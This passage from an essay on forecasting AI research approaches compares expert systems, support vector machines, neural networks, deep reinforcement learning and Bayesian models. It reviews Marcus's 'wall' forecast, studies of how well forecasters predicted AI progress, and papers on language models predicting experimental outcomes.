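| Approach | More computing and data | A new domain | Missing abilities | Outside users | Demonstrations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Bayesian models, 2015 | Mostly better inference in the same model | Months of expert work | Mostly built by hand | Few | Mostly chosen by the authors | Never took the lead; parts returned |
| Expert systems, 1985 | Little benefit | Interviews with experts, then new rules | Written by hand | Many companies | Customers' own problems | Faded within a decade |
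| Support vector machines, 2005 | Slow on large datasets | New features or a new kernel | Features designed by hand | Very many | Shared benchmarks | Lost the lead around 2012 |
| Neural networks, 2005 | Promising, but few large tests | Mostly new data | Learned | Few | Mixed | Took the lead around 2012 |
| Deep reinforcement learning from scratch, 2016 | Large benefit, given a simulator | A new simulator and new training | Learned by trial and error | Mostly researchers | Games with fast simulators | Mastered several games; returned as a later stage of training |

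Expert systems apply rules that programmers write down after interviewing specialists. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980, chose the parts for customers' computer orders and saved the company millions of dollars a year. Many companies copied the idea. But a faster computer only applied the same rules faster. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and about half of them changed each year as the products changed. The amount of upkeep was a warning sign while expert systems were still very popular.

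A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A function called a kernel, which measures how similar two examples are, lets the boundary curve. The standard method compares every pair of training examples, so 10,000 examples need about 100 million comparisons and a million examples need about a trillion. Simpler versions without this problem helped win the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, but they relied on image features that people had designed. A forecast made in 1998 that support vector machines would succeed over the next ten years would have been right, but the same forecast made in 2008 would have been wrong, so a forecast's deadline matters as much as the method it favors.

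Before 2012, neural networks looked weakest on adoption, since most researchers had abandoned them, but they had produced some good results. Convolutional networks were reading millions of cheques a day by the late 1990s. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used graphics processors to train networks for a traffic-sign contest run by a German university. Their networks recognised 99.5% of the signs, compared with 98.8% for the average person. A forecaster who looked for progress with more computation, on a test that someone else had set, could have found this result a year before Krizhevsky's.

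Deep reinforcement learning from scratch, which trains a network by trial and error starting from random weights, is the hardest case. It improved enormously with more computation. In 2019 OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. But it could play only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and another game would have required a new simulator and new training. In 2021 Facebook helped launch a contest for NetHack, an old game that generates a new dungeon each time. According to Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), a system of hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one. Reinforcement learning became far more useful once researchers applied it to language models that had already learned from text.

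In these cases, the best guides were how well a method scaled and how many resources it needed to move to a new domain, and they worked better together than separately. Deep reinforcement learning scaled well but needed a lot of resources to move to a new game. Adoption was the worst guide, because a forecaster relying on it would have picked expert systems in 1985 and support vector machines in 2005 over neural networks.

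Five cases are very few, though. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would match five yes-or-no outcomes one time in 32. Someone who tried five such questions would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck, and with 20 questions the chance would be 47%. Hindsight also affects the answers, because anyone who knows what happened in 2012 can easily describe the neural networks of 2005 as "promising".

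A forecaster who studied only the years since 2012 might learn only that deep learning always wins. In 1985, a forecaster who looked only at recent years would have favoured expert systems. Deep learning's supporters have also made wrong predictions. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. As of 2022, according to Marcus, it had not replaced a single radiologist.

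### Forecasts of a wall

Marcus's 2022 essay argued that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". Models larger than GPT-3 had improved little on some tests of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Given the start of a story about someone adding a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, GPT-3 had continued with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus thought hybrids of neural networks and symbols, such as AlphaGo, were the best way forward.

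If Marcus's "wall" meant that networks would soon stop getting better at reasoning, his forecast was wrong, because GPT-3's successors went on to solve open problems in mathematics. Marcus (2026) rejects that reading. He wrote in a May post that his essay was about whether pure scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence, and that its substance was "100% correct". He cited Claude Code, which combines a language model with code interpreters and other conventional software. In an earlier review of the essay, he conceded that he hadn't anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work.

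Marcus has a point about hybrids, since the leading agents do run a lot of code. Much of the recent progress also came from reinforcement learning rather than larger pretraining runs. But he predicted in the essay that deep learning would be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs, and in Claude Code the network determines what code to write and when to run it. That doesn't show that such systems are trustworthy, and he named no test for trustworthiness. Scientific American reports that Marcus thinks events are settling the dispute in his favour, while Sutton still believes that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". If the prediction had included a benchmark and a date, at least one of them would have had to concede something.

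Between 2020 and 2022, some contributors to online AI safety forums argued for probabilistic generative models. One thought that the world contains too many combinations of things for an AI to have a separate model of each, so it would need small generative models and a way to combine them. He accepted that the small models would probably be neural networks. Another expected models written as programs to be easier for people to understand, and pointed to game engines and epidemic simulators as large models that are still readable.

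The forecast about combinations underestimated ordinary networks. Image and video generators combine objects, styles and movements within a single model, although they sometimes give a property to the wrong object. The forecast about readable programs did somewhat better. Language models can now write the rules of an unfamiliar game as a short program that people can check, but the models themselves are still very hard to understand. One participant had objected that a program describing the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than one for handwriting, and no longer readable. Nobody has built such a program, so the objection is untested.

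### How well people forecast AI progress

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public underestimated progress most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

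Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. He predicted 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the same deadline, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were more optimistic than most.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, so his scoring penalty will be 0.86 if the solution is confirmed.

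He attributes his early errors partly to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at the bottom of a benchmark, where going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

People who followed AI closely made better forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, who answered a survey about 2025.

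| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human expert score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Their forecasts were worse for things other than benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

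Skill at forecasting other subjects doesn't seem to carry over fully to AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Expecting little change often works well on geopolitical questions, but it may be a bad habit in a field changing as fast as AI.

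AI systems may soon do some of this forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison left out the team discussion and updating that superforecasters normally do. Either way, questions that are settled quickly are a weak test of judgement about a research approach that may take ten years to succeed or fail.

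### Can anyone pick the better idea?

Experts struggle to predict even which of two research ideas will work better in a single experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from conference papers and asked which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs in language processing, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best specialist on each topic reached 60.0%, and a language model trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs reached 64.4%.

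On 45 pairs, these percentages mean 22, 27 and 29 correct answers, so the model beat the best experts by only two pairs. Its 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much firmer evidence that past results contain useful patterns. Without training on past results, leading models of the time did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that training raised a small model's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%.

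Wen and colleagues also found that the experts were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that didn't work. Forecasters could be especially likely to make this mistake with structured Bayesian models, because much of the models' appeal is their mathematics.

Newer models have some of this skill without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to predict how 288 proposed changes would affect results on eight machine-learning tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large effects, much as human forecasters underestimated AI progress.

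Models can also do well when they learn from each experiment before choosing the next. Jaffe and Sherburn (*TasteVal*, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same amount of computing time and a separate program to write the code. They chose tasks for their quick feedback. Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, although the uncertainty was large (a 1.15-fold to 4.37-fold advantage).

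Good judgement is difficult even to define without feedback. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. The researchers initially agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, and after Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a large difference in scores, agreement rose to an estimated 77% on the remaining 92 pairs. The best model matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. But nobody carried out the proposals, so *TASTE* measures agreement with experts and can't show who was right.

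*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar problem. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that research communities pursue. The AI proposals fell well short, and in blind reviews experts gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Unusual ideas are probably worse in most cases, but a proposal to train large neural networks would have scored poorly on a test like this in 2005.

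Both people and models seem to judge research best when results arrive quickly, so a forecaster should break a ten-year claim into questions that can be answered sooner. For example, Lake and colleagues planned to extend BPL to speech. In 2015 a forecaster could have asked whether, by the end of 2017, a version of BPL would learn new spoken words from one example as well as people do. A second question could have been whether anyone outside the original group would apply BPL to a third kind of data by the end of 2018. Neither happened, and both answers would have been known before GPT-3 existed.
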